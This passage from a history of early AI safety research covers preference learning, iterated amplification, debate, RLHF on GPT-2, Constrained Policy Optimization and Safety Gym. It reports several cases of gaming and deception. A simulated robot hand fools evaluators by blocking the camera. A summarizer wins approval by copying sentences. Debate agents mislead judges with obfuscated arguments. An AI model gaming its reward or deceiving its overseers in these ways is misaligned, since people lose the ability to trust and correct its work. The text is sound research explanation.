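Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike and colleagues explained that an agent keeps reaching new situations after the feedback stops, and the reward model has no human judgments of them. If the model overestimates the reward in some of these situations, the agent learns to seek them out. Clark and Amodei had warned of this danger. The remedy in 2017 was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training.

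That remedy does not help when the person judging is wrong. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved, and more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge, but they could do this only after someone had noticed the error.

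The method also does not address safe exploration, because people compare clips of what the agent has already done and never see most of its behavior.

OpenAI presented the work as representative of its safety team and said it planned to collaborate further with DeepMind on topics that "touch on long-term AI safety". The announcement lists Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray as its authors. Ray was not an author of the paper, but the announcement links him to preference learning two years before his work on safe exploration appeared.

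### Iterated amplification

A different camera angle would have shown that the robot only appeared to grasp the object, but some tasks are too large for a person to judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI system could imitate human opinions about the designs, but those opinions may be poor. Waiting ten years to see how each design works out is too slow. Using a short-term proxy such as user satisfaction can lead to reward hacking, because an agent may learn to manipulate the users who give the ratings.

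Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, a method for building judgments on large questions from smaller judgments that people can handle. A person, H, answers a question with help from several copies of an AI system, X. H breaks the question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and H combines the answers. To compare designs for a transport system, H might ask what each design costs, which routes it serves badly, and what its risks are. H and the copies together should give a better answer than X alone, so X can train on their answers.

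At first X answers at random and is no help, but H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X. X learns to copy these answers too, and the range of questions it can answer keeps growing. To save human time, a third component learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training examples.

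If this works, X comes to approximate an enormous team of copies of H. The goal comes from H's decisions rather than from a written reward function. H decides what to ask and how to weigh the answers, for example how much a shorter journey is worth compared with a quieter street. After training, X answers directly and may reason quite differently from the steps H took.

The experiments were much simpler than this. They used five computational puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One puzzle involved a rule for shuffling 64 items, and the question was where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. To find where an item would be after eight shuffles, the program first asked where it would be after four, then where an item in that position would be after four more. Splitting the questions further led to single shuffles, which the system could look up. The other puzzles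 included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a chain of definitions.

A system trained by amplification learned all five puzzles nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It took slightly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, while the system trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The small number of calls matters because in real use each call would take a person's time, although the researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more.

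Errors can build up because an answer depends on several subanswers being right. If X were right on 95 percent of four-shuffle questions, and its errors were independent, it would get about 90 percent of the eight-shuffle ones right this way. In the experiments, accuracy dropped slightly with each level of splitting, but further training brought it back up.

The main uncertainty is whether people can split real problems usefully, and the authors acknowledged that their experiments "don't shed any light" on this. They were optimistic because the split need not be efficient. X can still learn something if ten copies of it working together do even 10 percent better than one. They noted that human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, and argued that copies of X would have neither problem because each copy trains only to answer the question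 it receives. This last argument assumes that the copies have learned to answer as intended, which is part of what the method has to achieve. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as "in its very early stages".

### Debate

Amplification relies on a person to think of the right subquestions. In May 2018, a few months before the amplification experiments appeared, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested giving that job to an opponent. The three researchers had the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

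Two AI agents receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate.

In their example, someone asks two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear every argument about both places, because each agent has a reason to attack the other's weakest point. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues considered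 an empirical question.

They also had an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this argument, an efficient computer program takes the place of the human judge. On its own, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If a single agent proposes solutions for the program to check, it can handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than the class of problems the program can handle with a single agent.

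Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She has to say how many fall in each half of the range, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 above. Bob knows the upper half contains only 10, so he challenges that count. Alice splits the upper half the same way, Bob challenges one of the new counts, and after a few more rounds they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13 and rules for Bob. To reject Alice's total, the judge only had to do some addition and check one number.

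The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes on the final step. Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy, and tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each digit. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, with one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The table shows the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the share of debates that the honest player won, the latter averaged over who moved first.

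| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player did much better when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, especially with four pixels. Without that rule, the liar could wait to see which pixels the honest player revealed and then choose a wrong digit that still fitted them. To test the rule, the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted the liar as the winner if any of them succeeded.

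A search program, not a trained model, chose each of the debaters' moves by trying out 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested strong play but did not show that training would produce it. The comparison with random pixels also favors debate, since an honest player who simply picked informative pixels would help the judge even without an opponent. OpenAI noted that it was particularly easy for the dishonest player to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

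Irving and colleagues had only informal results with people. They built a website where two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but left formal tests for later.

Much of their paper is about how debate might fail. Judges may prefer the answer they already believed. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that narrows to a single point may handle these badly. An argument may also depend on concepts that the judge doesn't understand. They admitted that training very capable systems to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They argued that debate gives each agent a reason to expose the other's deceptions, whereas rewarding both for apparent honesty would let them agree on a lie. They also considered an agent that could manipulate a person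 into doing dangerous things through text alone, and recommended keeping statements short so that the opponent could point out the attempt.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Amplification and debate both need AI systems that can discuss things with people in ordinary language. As a step towards this, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text-generating model. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the paper, as they had those on preferences, amplification and debate.

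People now compared pieces of text instead of clips. GPT-2 produced four continuations of a passage, and a hired labeller picked the best. The reward model scored each whole continuation, and the formula for predicting the labeller's choice had four terms in the denominator instead of two. If all four scores are equal, each continuation has a 0.25 probability of being chosen.

A language model that maximizes a learned reward without any other restriction soon stops writing sensible text. In a test with an automatic measure of positive sentiment as the reward, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

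R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, and r is the score from the reward model. π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to the continuation, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary ten times as likely, the logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1, the value they used for news articles, the penalty is 0.23. This is a moderate deduction, because they had scaled the reward model so that its scores on the original model's texts had a standard deviation of 1. The average of the logarithm over the texts that the model in training writes is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

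The penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of writing the reward model was trained on and can be trusted to judge. In some runs the researchers set a target for the divergence and adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2 percent per step when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. This is much like the Lagrangian method in constrained RL, which raises a penalty while a limit is exceeded and lowers it once the limit is met. Here the limit was on the distance from an earlier model, and there was no separate measure of harm.

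The method needed little data for simple changes of style. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for vivid physical description. Using 20,000 comparisons instead made no clear difference. Labellers also preferred the sentiment model to one trained on the automatic sentiment measure 77 percent of the time.

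Summarizing was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 comparisons for news articles and another 60,000 for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 84 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for Reddit. These high rates were suspicious, and the researchers found that the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source, 98 percent of the time for news and 71 percent for Reddit. A simple program that always copied the first three sentences beat the trained model in 60 percent of news comparisons and 55 percent of Reddit ones.

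One advantage of copying was accuracy, since a sentence taken from an article usually remains true. OpenAI's researchers checked 30 summaries from each collection and found 29 accurate for news and 26 for Reddit, compared with 6 out of 30 on each for the original GPT-2. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copying may have been the easiest way for the model to follow them. This does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to good human summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied, which taught the model to copy.

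The evaluation could not reveal this on its own, because the labellers who judged the finished models came from the same pool as those who had trained them. Their judgments were also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues compared four samples themselves, they picked the same one about 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. They agreed with the hired labellers only around 40 percent of the time. They thought poor data was the main limit on their results, and partly blamed the practice of collecting comparisons continuously during training, which left little time to check anyone's work. They planned to collect comparisons in batches in future.

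During an overnight training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the penalty, so the model kept producing fluent English while being trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They proposed letting any labeller stop the process, as workers can by pulling a cord in Toyota's factories.

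### Later use and remaining weaknesses

In its next summarization project, OpenAI hired a few contractors directly and put much more effort into the quality of their comparisons. The general method is now best known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a stage in training chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A user's prompt replaces the game, and the assistant's reply replaces the clip. The reward model and the penalty for drift serve the same purposes as in the 2017 and 2019 papers.

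Better labellers can reduce careless shortcuts, but they can't judge what they can't see or understand. A reward model trained on their choices will learn to give high scores to work that looks right to them. The problem that amplification and debate were supposed to solve has become more pressing since 2018, as AI systems take on work that few people could check.

Later tests of debate have had mixed results. Beth Barnes and Christiano organized debates between people in 2020, mostly on physics questions with counterintuitive answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano found and called *obfuscated arguments*. A debater on the wrong side could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater had no short way to refute it. This is direct evidence against the claim that lying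 is harder than refuting a lie, at least for some forms of debate.

Other researchers had people debate questions about short stories and found that the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported an improvement on the same set of questions. It attributed the different result to longer debates, to judges who could not read the story at all, and to letting judges question the debaters. The 2024 paper then found a gain when language models learned to debate by playing against themselves. The researchers could tell when a judge had been misled because the story questions had known answers, which would not be available for the transport designs that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had in mind.

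## Constrained Policy Optimization, 2017

In 2017, while Christiano and colleagues were teaching agents what to aim for, Achiam, Held and colleagues published *Constrained Policy Optimization*. It introduced a method, CPO, for agents that already have a goal and must stay within a safety limit while pursuing it. The paper described CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm for training under such a limit to guarantee that every policy produced during training would at least nearly meet it. Earlier methods for neural networks guaranteed this only for the final policy, if at all.

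### Reward and cost as separate numbers

CPO works in a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a setting that Eitan Altman treated at length in a 1999 book of that name. A CMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process with two additions. One is a cost function, which gives a number at each step just as the reward does. It might be 1 whenever a robot arm touches a person and 0 otherwise. The other is a limit, d. If J(π) stands for the expected return of a policy π, and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, the task is to

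maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A designer can add more cost functions, each with its own limit. Since the 1980s, mathematicians have had methods for finding the best policy when there are few states and actions and the effect of every action is known. A walking robot with dozens of sensors is too complicated for those methods, so it has to learn a policy from experience.

CPO's limit applies to the average cost across episodes. With a limit of 25, a policy is acceptable if its cost is 0 in half of its episodes and 50, twice the limit, in the other half. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) mentions stricter versions, such as a bound on the probability of a very high-cost episode.

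### The trouble with a fixed fine

Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event and running ordinary RL would be simpler, but the agent can still learn unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines.

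Some made-up figures show how hard it is to choose the fine. Suppose a reckless car completes 200 trips a month and has three collisions, while a careful one completes 120 trips and has one. At $10 a trip, the reckless car earns more if the fine is below $400. If the fine is above $1,200, even careful driving loses money and the car does best by staying parked. A fine of $600 makes careful driving the best choice. But if the fare doubles to $20, both thresholds double too, and a $600 fine produces reckless driving. The designer has to know what each style of driving would earn before training reveals it. It is much easier to say that one collision a month is acceptable and let the algorithm look for the fine.

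Achiam and colleagues saw both failures in a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which earned reward for running in a circle and paid a penalty for leaving a safe area. When they set the penalty at 1, the robot ran up huge costs. When they set it at 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. (The 2017 paper prints this penalty with a plus sign, an evident slip that the thesis corrects.)

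Achiam adds in the thesis that even a well-chosen penalty may work only for the finished policy. A penalty that makes a trained car drive carefully does not necessarily keep its collisions within the limit while it is still learning.

### Adjusting the fine during training

The *Lagrangian method* changes the fine as training goes on. It combines the reward, the cost and the limit in one expression:

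L(π, ν) = J(π) − ν (J_C(π) − d)

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is the penalty per unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to make L larger and adjusts ν to make L smaller. When the cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so a larger ν makes L smaller and the penalty goes up. When the cost is below the limit, the penalty comes down, though never below zero. The rule for each update is

new ν = max(0, ν + α (J_C(π) − d))

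where α is a step size. Take a limit of 25, a measured cost of 60, a step size of 0.01 and a current penalty of 0.5. The cost is 35 over the limit, and 0.01 × 35 is 0.35, so the new penalty is 0.85. If the policy then improves and its cost falls to 10, the next update subtracts 0.15 and the penalty becomes 0.70.

The weakness of this method is that the penalty adjusts slowly. Suppose the robot has just discovered a dangerous behaviour that earns a high reward, and only a penalty of 5 would deter it. Starting from 0.5, with the cost stuck at 60, the rule needs 13 updates to reach 5, and the robot breaks the limit throughout. A larger step size shortens the delay but can overshoot, which makes the policy needlessly cautious until the penalty falls again. Methods of this type provably end up at a policy that meets the limit, but the proof does not cover the policies before it.

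### The trust region

To control every policy during training, an algorithm has to predict the cost of a new policy before running it, using only data from the old policy. The prediction is reliable only for small changes to the policy. For example, a walking robot's data may show that leaning forward slightly makes it faster. If the next policy leans forward a lot, the robot may fall over and end up in positions that the data does not contain.

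Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how small the changes need to be when the aim is to increase reward. Their method, TRPO, uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more return the agent can expect from that action than from its usual behaviour in the same state. To predict how well a new policy will do, TRPO averages the advantages of the actions it would choose, but over the states that the old policy visited. Schulman and colleagues proved that

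return of new policy ≥ predicted return − C × D

where D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. (The KL divergence is the measure of distance between probability distributions that OpenAI later used to keep GPT-2 close to its original version.) The constant C is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. An algorithm that always maximizes the right-hand side can never make the policy worse.

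But C is so large (39,600 when γ is 0.99 and ε is 1) that the algorithm would barely change the policy. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit, δ, on how far each update could move the policy. The policies within that limit make up the *trust region*. They also measured the average divergence over the states visited instead of the largest, because a separate limit for every state would have made the problem impractical to solve. They had no proof for either change. Even so, TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and performance usually improved from one update to the next.

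Achiam and colleagues supplied some of the missing theory by proving a new bound on the difference in return between two policies. The bound depends on the average divergence between the policies, which is the quantity TRPO limits in practice. Peter Chen independently derived an equivalent bound at about the same time. The bound applies to costs as well as rewards, since both add up over an episode. An algorithm can therefore predict both from the same data and bound the error in each prediction.

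### One update of CPO

CPO makes the same kind of prediction for costs as TRPO makes for rewards. For a new policy π and the current policy π_k,

predicted cost = J_C(π_k) + (average cost advantage) / (1 − γ)

The cost advantage of an action is the extra cost the agent can expect from it compared with its usual behaviour. Each update then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the current policy for many episodes and records rewards and costs. The algorithm uses them to estimate g, the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises reward fastest, and b, the same for cost. It also calculates c, the current cost minus the limit.
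2. It looks for the change in parameters, x, that solves a small problem: maximize g·x, subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ. The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second keeps the policy within the trust region, and the matrix H describes how quickly the divergence grows as the parameters change.
3. If no change satisfies both conditions, the algorithm ignores reward and takes the largest step within the trust region that reduces cost. This is the recovery step.
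4. It tests the proposed policy against the recorded episodes, and shortens the step until the estimates computed from them meet the conditions.

An example with two parameters shows how the small problem works. Suppose raising either parameter by 1 adds 1 to the reward. Raising the first by 1 also adds 50 to the cost, while raising the second does not affect it. For simplicity, suppose the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Without a cost limit, the best step would raise both parameters by about 0.71, and the predicted cost would rise by about 35.

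- The cost is 25 and so is the limit. The first parameter can't go up, so the algorithm leaves it alone and raises the second by 1.
- The cost is 35. It has to come down by 10, so the algorithm lowers the first parameter by 0.2 and spends the rest of the step raising the second by 0.98.
- The cost is 85. Getting back to 25 would mean lowering the first parameter by 1.2, which is outside the circle. The recovery step lowers it by 1 and leaves the second alone, for a predicted cost of 35.

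A real policy has thousands of parameters, but the problem is not much harder to solve, because the answer always has the form

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹ (g − νb)

and with one cost function, the algorithm has to find only the two numbers λ and ν. Achiam and colleagues derived a formula for them. The number λ sets the length of the step, and ν is again a penalty on cost. In the example it is 0.020 when the cost is at the limit and 0.024 when the cost is 10 over. The Lagrangian method would have to move between those values by its update rule, whereas CPO calculates the penalty from scratch each time. This is the main difference between the two methods, and it is why CPO can respond at once when the agent discovers something dangerous.

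### What the guarantee covers

If an update solves its problem exactly, before any of the simplifications in the small version, then the cost of the new policy satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

In this bound, π_{k+1} is the new policy, d is the limit, δ is the size of the trust region, and γ is the discount factor. The symbol ε_C is how much the new policy's actions change the expected cost, on average, in the state where that change is largest. The term after d is the most by which the new policy can exceed the limit. It shrinks as the trust region gets smaller, so a designer can make training safer by accepting slower learning.

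The bound is loose, though. Achiam and colleagues set γ at 0.995 and δ at 0.01 in their experiments, which makes the bound d plus about 5,600 times ε_C. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of only 200. So with the limit of 10 used for the Ant robot, the bound excludes nothing unless ε_C is below about 0.034. This would require that the new policy's actions make almost no difference to expected cost in any state. The formula is a good argument for small steps, but it gives little assurance that the robot would be safe.

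A stricter version of the update penalizes divergence between the old and new policies, subtracting one penalty from the reward and adding another to the predicted cost. With this version, if the starting policy meets the limit, every later one will too. Achiam and colleagues rejected it because the steps would be too small when γ is close to 1, the same reason Schulman and colleagues had rejected the stricter version of their own update.

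The practical algorithm is further from the theory than the formula shows. It treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy, and the divergence as quadratic. It estimates all three from a finite number of episodes and approximates H⁻¹, because inverting such a large matrix would take too long. The check in step 4 catches some errors, but it relies on the same episodes. The bound also doesn't apply after a recovery step, because the problem has no solution at that point.

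To leave a margin for these errors, Achiam and colleagues had the algorithm limit a quantity larger than the real cost. They trained a second network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (20 for the larger robots), and added this probability to the cost. They called this *cost shaping*. It also warns the agent early, because a robot walking towards the edge of the safe area incurs a cost before it gets there.

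CPO does not prevent an agent's first unsafe actions, because it learns which actions to avoid from costs the agent has already incurred. It is therefore better suited to harms that are tolerable in small numbers than to harms that must never happen.

### Circles, apples and bombs

The experiments used two tasks. In Circle, a robot earned reward for running fast around a wide circle but incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. Only the cost kept the robot in the strip, since there were no walls. Its best strategy was to run along the strip's edges. In Gather, the robot earned a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb.

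Achiam and colleagues used three simulated robots. Point was a moving dot with two controls, Ant had four legs and eight controls, and Humanoid had ten controls and a state described by 102 numbers. They trained all three on Circle, and Point and Ant on Gather as well, repeating each experiment 5 times for Point and 10 times for the others. The constraint limits ranged from 0.1 for Point in Gather, or about one bomb in ten episodes, to 10 for Ant and Humanoid in Circle.

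"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with ordinary TRPO, which ignored the cost, and with the Lagrangian method. To make the second comparison fair, the paper gave the Lagrangian method the same trust region as CPO. It also tried two step sizes for the Lagrangian penalty and reported the better one, 0.01.

TRPO exceeded the cost limits, which confirmed that reward and safety conflicted in these tasks. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five experiments and kept it there, with an almost exact match in the two that used Point. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but strayed from it earlier. In Circle, for instance, Ant roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its cost then rose sharply because the penalty was still set for a robot that couldn't run.

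When Achiam and colleagues started the Lagrangian method's penalty at 1,000 instead of 0, the Point robot stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. They argued that a high starting penalty would not always keep a robot within the limit, because the penalty might have fallen by the time the robot discovered another dangerous behavior.

The main results measured the enlarged cost, which included the predicted risk, in every experiment except Point's Gather task, which was too short to need it. The algorithms were limiting this enlarged cost, but the real cost is what matters for safety, and a separate test with Ant measured it. When the predicted risk was added, a technique called cost shaping, CPO's approximation errors almost disappeared. Without it, the robot still came close to meeting the limit.

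These results support CPO on the tasks that Achiam and colleagues chose, but they are weaker evidence that it beats the Lagrangian method in general. They compared the methods by looking at graphs of cost during training, with no single score for how often or how badly each method broke the limit. CPO also needed some tuning, because with Ant and Humanoid, one common setting for estimating cost advantages greatly exaggerated the effect of each change on cost and led to unsafe steps, so they searched for a better one. In the thesis, Achiam reprints the comparison but adds that "the story is complicated", since OpenAI had by then found Lagrangian methods more reliable than CPO on a wider set of tasks.

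The amount of training is another reason for caution. Ant took 100,000 simulated steps for each update, and about 35 million in total by the time it learned to run. That is too much for a real robot, especially one that still has to learn where the danger is.

### A Berkeley project

The 2017 CPO paper lists Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley, and only Abbeel has OpenAI as a second affiliation. His two affiliations match the label "OpenAI + UC Berkeley" on slides from a 2016 talk by Schulman and Abbeel. CPO was not a product of OpenAI's safety team, though Achiam later worked at OpenAI, and Ray and colleagues list it as his affiliation in 2019.

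Achiam arrived at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017. "Constrained Policy Optimization" appeared that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which meets in the summer and takes submissions months earlier, so the main work must have come before the internship. According to the acknowledgements, a Berkeley-based research centre on secure technology, funded by the US National Science Foundation, supported Achiam, while Berkeley Deep Drive and Siemens supported the project. Siemens researchers had tried to explore safely with a simulated gas turbine nine years earlier. The acknowledgements do not mention OpenAI.

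TRPO also came from Berkeley, where all five of its authors were in 2015. One of them, John Schulman, had moved to OpenAI by the time he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". So OpenAI acquired this approach to safe exploration largely by hiring people who had learned it in the same university department.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" gives practical reasons for safety. According to its abstract, systems that "physically interact with or around humans" should satisfy safety constraints. Its closing discussion presents CPO as a step towards using RL in the real world, where limits on behaviour are sometimes necessary. Neither passage mentions highly capable AI or existential risk. The paper cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", along with Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper on safe exploration, so the Berkeley researchers knew of the agenda that Amodei had brought to OpenAI. But anyone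 writing about safe exploration in 2017 had good reason to cite "Concrete Problems", whatever they thought about the long-term future.

In the abstract, Achiam and colleagues also give a reason for using constraints that has little to do with physical danger. They write that it can be "more convenient" to specify a reward and constraints than to design all of an agent's behaviour through the reward. This comes close to the problem that Clark and Amodei had described with the boat race, where a plausible score led to absurd behaviour. But CPO takes the cost function as given. In Circle, someone had to define the strip, and CPO would have kept the robot within it even if they had drawn it in the wrong place.

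## Safety Gym and its benchmark results, 2019

Achiam and colleagues had tested CPO on tasks they chose themselves, and other researchers used different tasks and measures, so it was hard to tell which methods worked best. DeepMind had published a set of small puzzles for testing AI safety, but only one was meant for safe exploration. In November 2019 Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with a standard way of scoring algorithms. OpenAI expected developers to one day measure a system's safety just as they measured its accuracy, and thought governments could use such measures in safety standards.

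### Robots, tasks and hazards

Each Safety Gym environment puts one of three robots in a cluttered arena:

- Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for going forwards or backwards.
- Car has two independently driven wheels and has to coordinate them both to turn and to go straight.
- Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Its designers wanted even random movements to keep it upright and carry it some distance.

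The robot has to reach a marked spot (Goal), press the highlighted button among several (Button), or push a box to a marked spot (Push). Each time it succeeds, a new target appears, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The robot earns a large reward for each success and small ones for getting closer.

Five kinds of object can make the arena unsafe. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can enter but shouldn't. Vases are fragile blocks that it should not touch or move, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. The benchmark assigns a cost of 1 to any step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 to every other step. This scoring is simple, but it treats nudging a vase the same as colliding with a gremlin.

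Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels, which makes 27 environments. The nine at level 0 contain nothing unsafe, so researchers can use them to check that an algorithm can learn the task. The other 18 have safety costs, and the arena is more crowded at level 2 than at level 1. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorizing a route.

### Three measures

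Safety Gym reports reward and cost separately because a combined score can hide unsafe behavior. Suppose one robot earns a reward of 20 with 60 unsafe steps, and another earns 10 with 10 unsafe steps. With a penalty of 0.2 per unsafe step, both score 8, although the first robot was unsafe six times as often. Ray and colleagues also argue that there is usually a level of cost below which further reductions don't make a system meaningfully safer. A cost limit can be set at that level. Safety Gym supplies the cost signal, and the user chooses the limit.

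They recommend three measures:

1. *Final return* is the average reward per episode at the end of training.
2. *Final violation* is the amount by which the average cost per episode exceeds the limit at the end of training.
3. *Cost rate* is the total cost over all of training, divided by the number of steps.

Only the cost rate covers what the robot did while it was learning. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so a run with a cost rate of 0.025 or less met the limit on average over all of training.

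"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" called its use of cost rate as a measure "potentially controversial" and acknowledged a weakness. A robot whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 from one episode to the next has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, even though the first is less stable and exceeds the limit half the time. Averaging over a long run can also hide a dangerous start. If the cost rate is 0.1 for the first million steps and 0.01 for the next nine million, the overall rate is 0.019. This is below the permitted 0.025, although the robot began at four times that rate.

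Ray and colleagues still preferred the cost rate to counting only the costs above the limit, because equal numbers of unsafe events usually carry equal risk. An agent can also do a lot of harm while staying within the limit. Over 10 million steps, a cost rate of 0.025 amounts to 250,000 unsafe steps, which is harmless in a simulator but would be absurd in a factory. They suggested that algorithms with a memory of past experience, or a learned model of their surroundings, might learn from fewer unsafe events.

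### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. Two of them, TRPO and PPO, ignored the cost. PPO is a standard RL algorithm that, like TRPO, keeps each new policy close to the last one. The other three were Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, which adjust a penalty on cost during training, and CPO, which recalculates the penalty at every update. They trained each algorithm three times per environment with different random seeds, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. They tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results might not reflect each algorithm's best performance.

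To average over environments with different scales, they expressed every result relative to PPO's. A return of 0.5 means half of PPO's return. A violation of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO's did, and 0 means that the algorithm met the limit. These are the averages over the 18 environments:

| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
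| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method by exceeding the cost limit. In an environment where PPO's cost is 75 per episode, CPO's violation of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 55, more than double the limit of 25, while TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.018 would mean about 26. The benchmark ranks any agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it, regardless of reward. Without this rule, an algorithm could improve its rank simply by taking more risks.

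The rule is harsh, however, because it would rank a robot that stands still and never does anything unsafe above one that works well but goes slightly over the limit. Readers can tell from the return when an algorithm has met the limit by giving up on the task.

### Why CPO did worse than in 2017

In its announcement, OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO", the opposite of what Achiam and colleagues had found in 2017. Achiam co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the Safety Gym paper, and he writes in his thesis that Safety Gym revealed "the limits of CPO" and inspired him to try a different direction.

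Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's approximation errors, and inferred that their environments were harder than those used to test it before. CPO's cost predictions are probably less accurate in a crowded arena that changes every episode than in a fixed strip. The Lagrangian methods also use approximations, but they respond to measured costs.

The 2019 version of CPO also omitted cost shaping, an added warning of predicted risk that had almost eliminated the effect of CPO's errors in one 2017 test. It used less data per update, with 60,000 steps for Doggo compared with 100,000 for the four-legged Ant in 2017. This version of CPO failed on the benchmark's tasks, but the results therefore don't show how much of the failure came from the harder tasks and how much from the changes to the method.

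### The failure on Doggo

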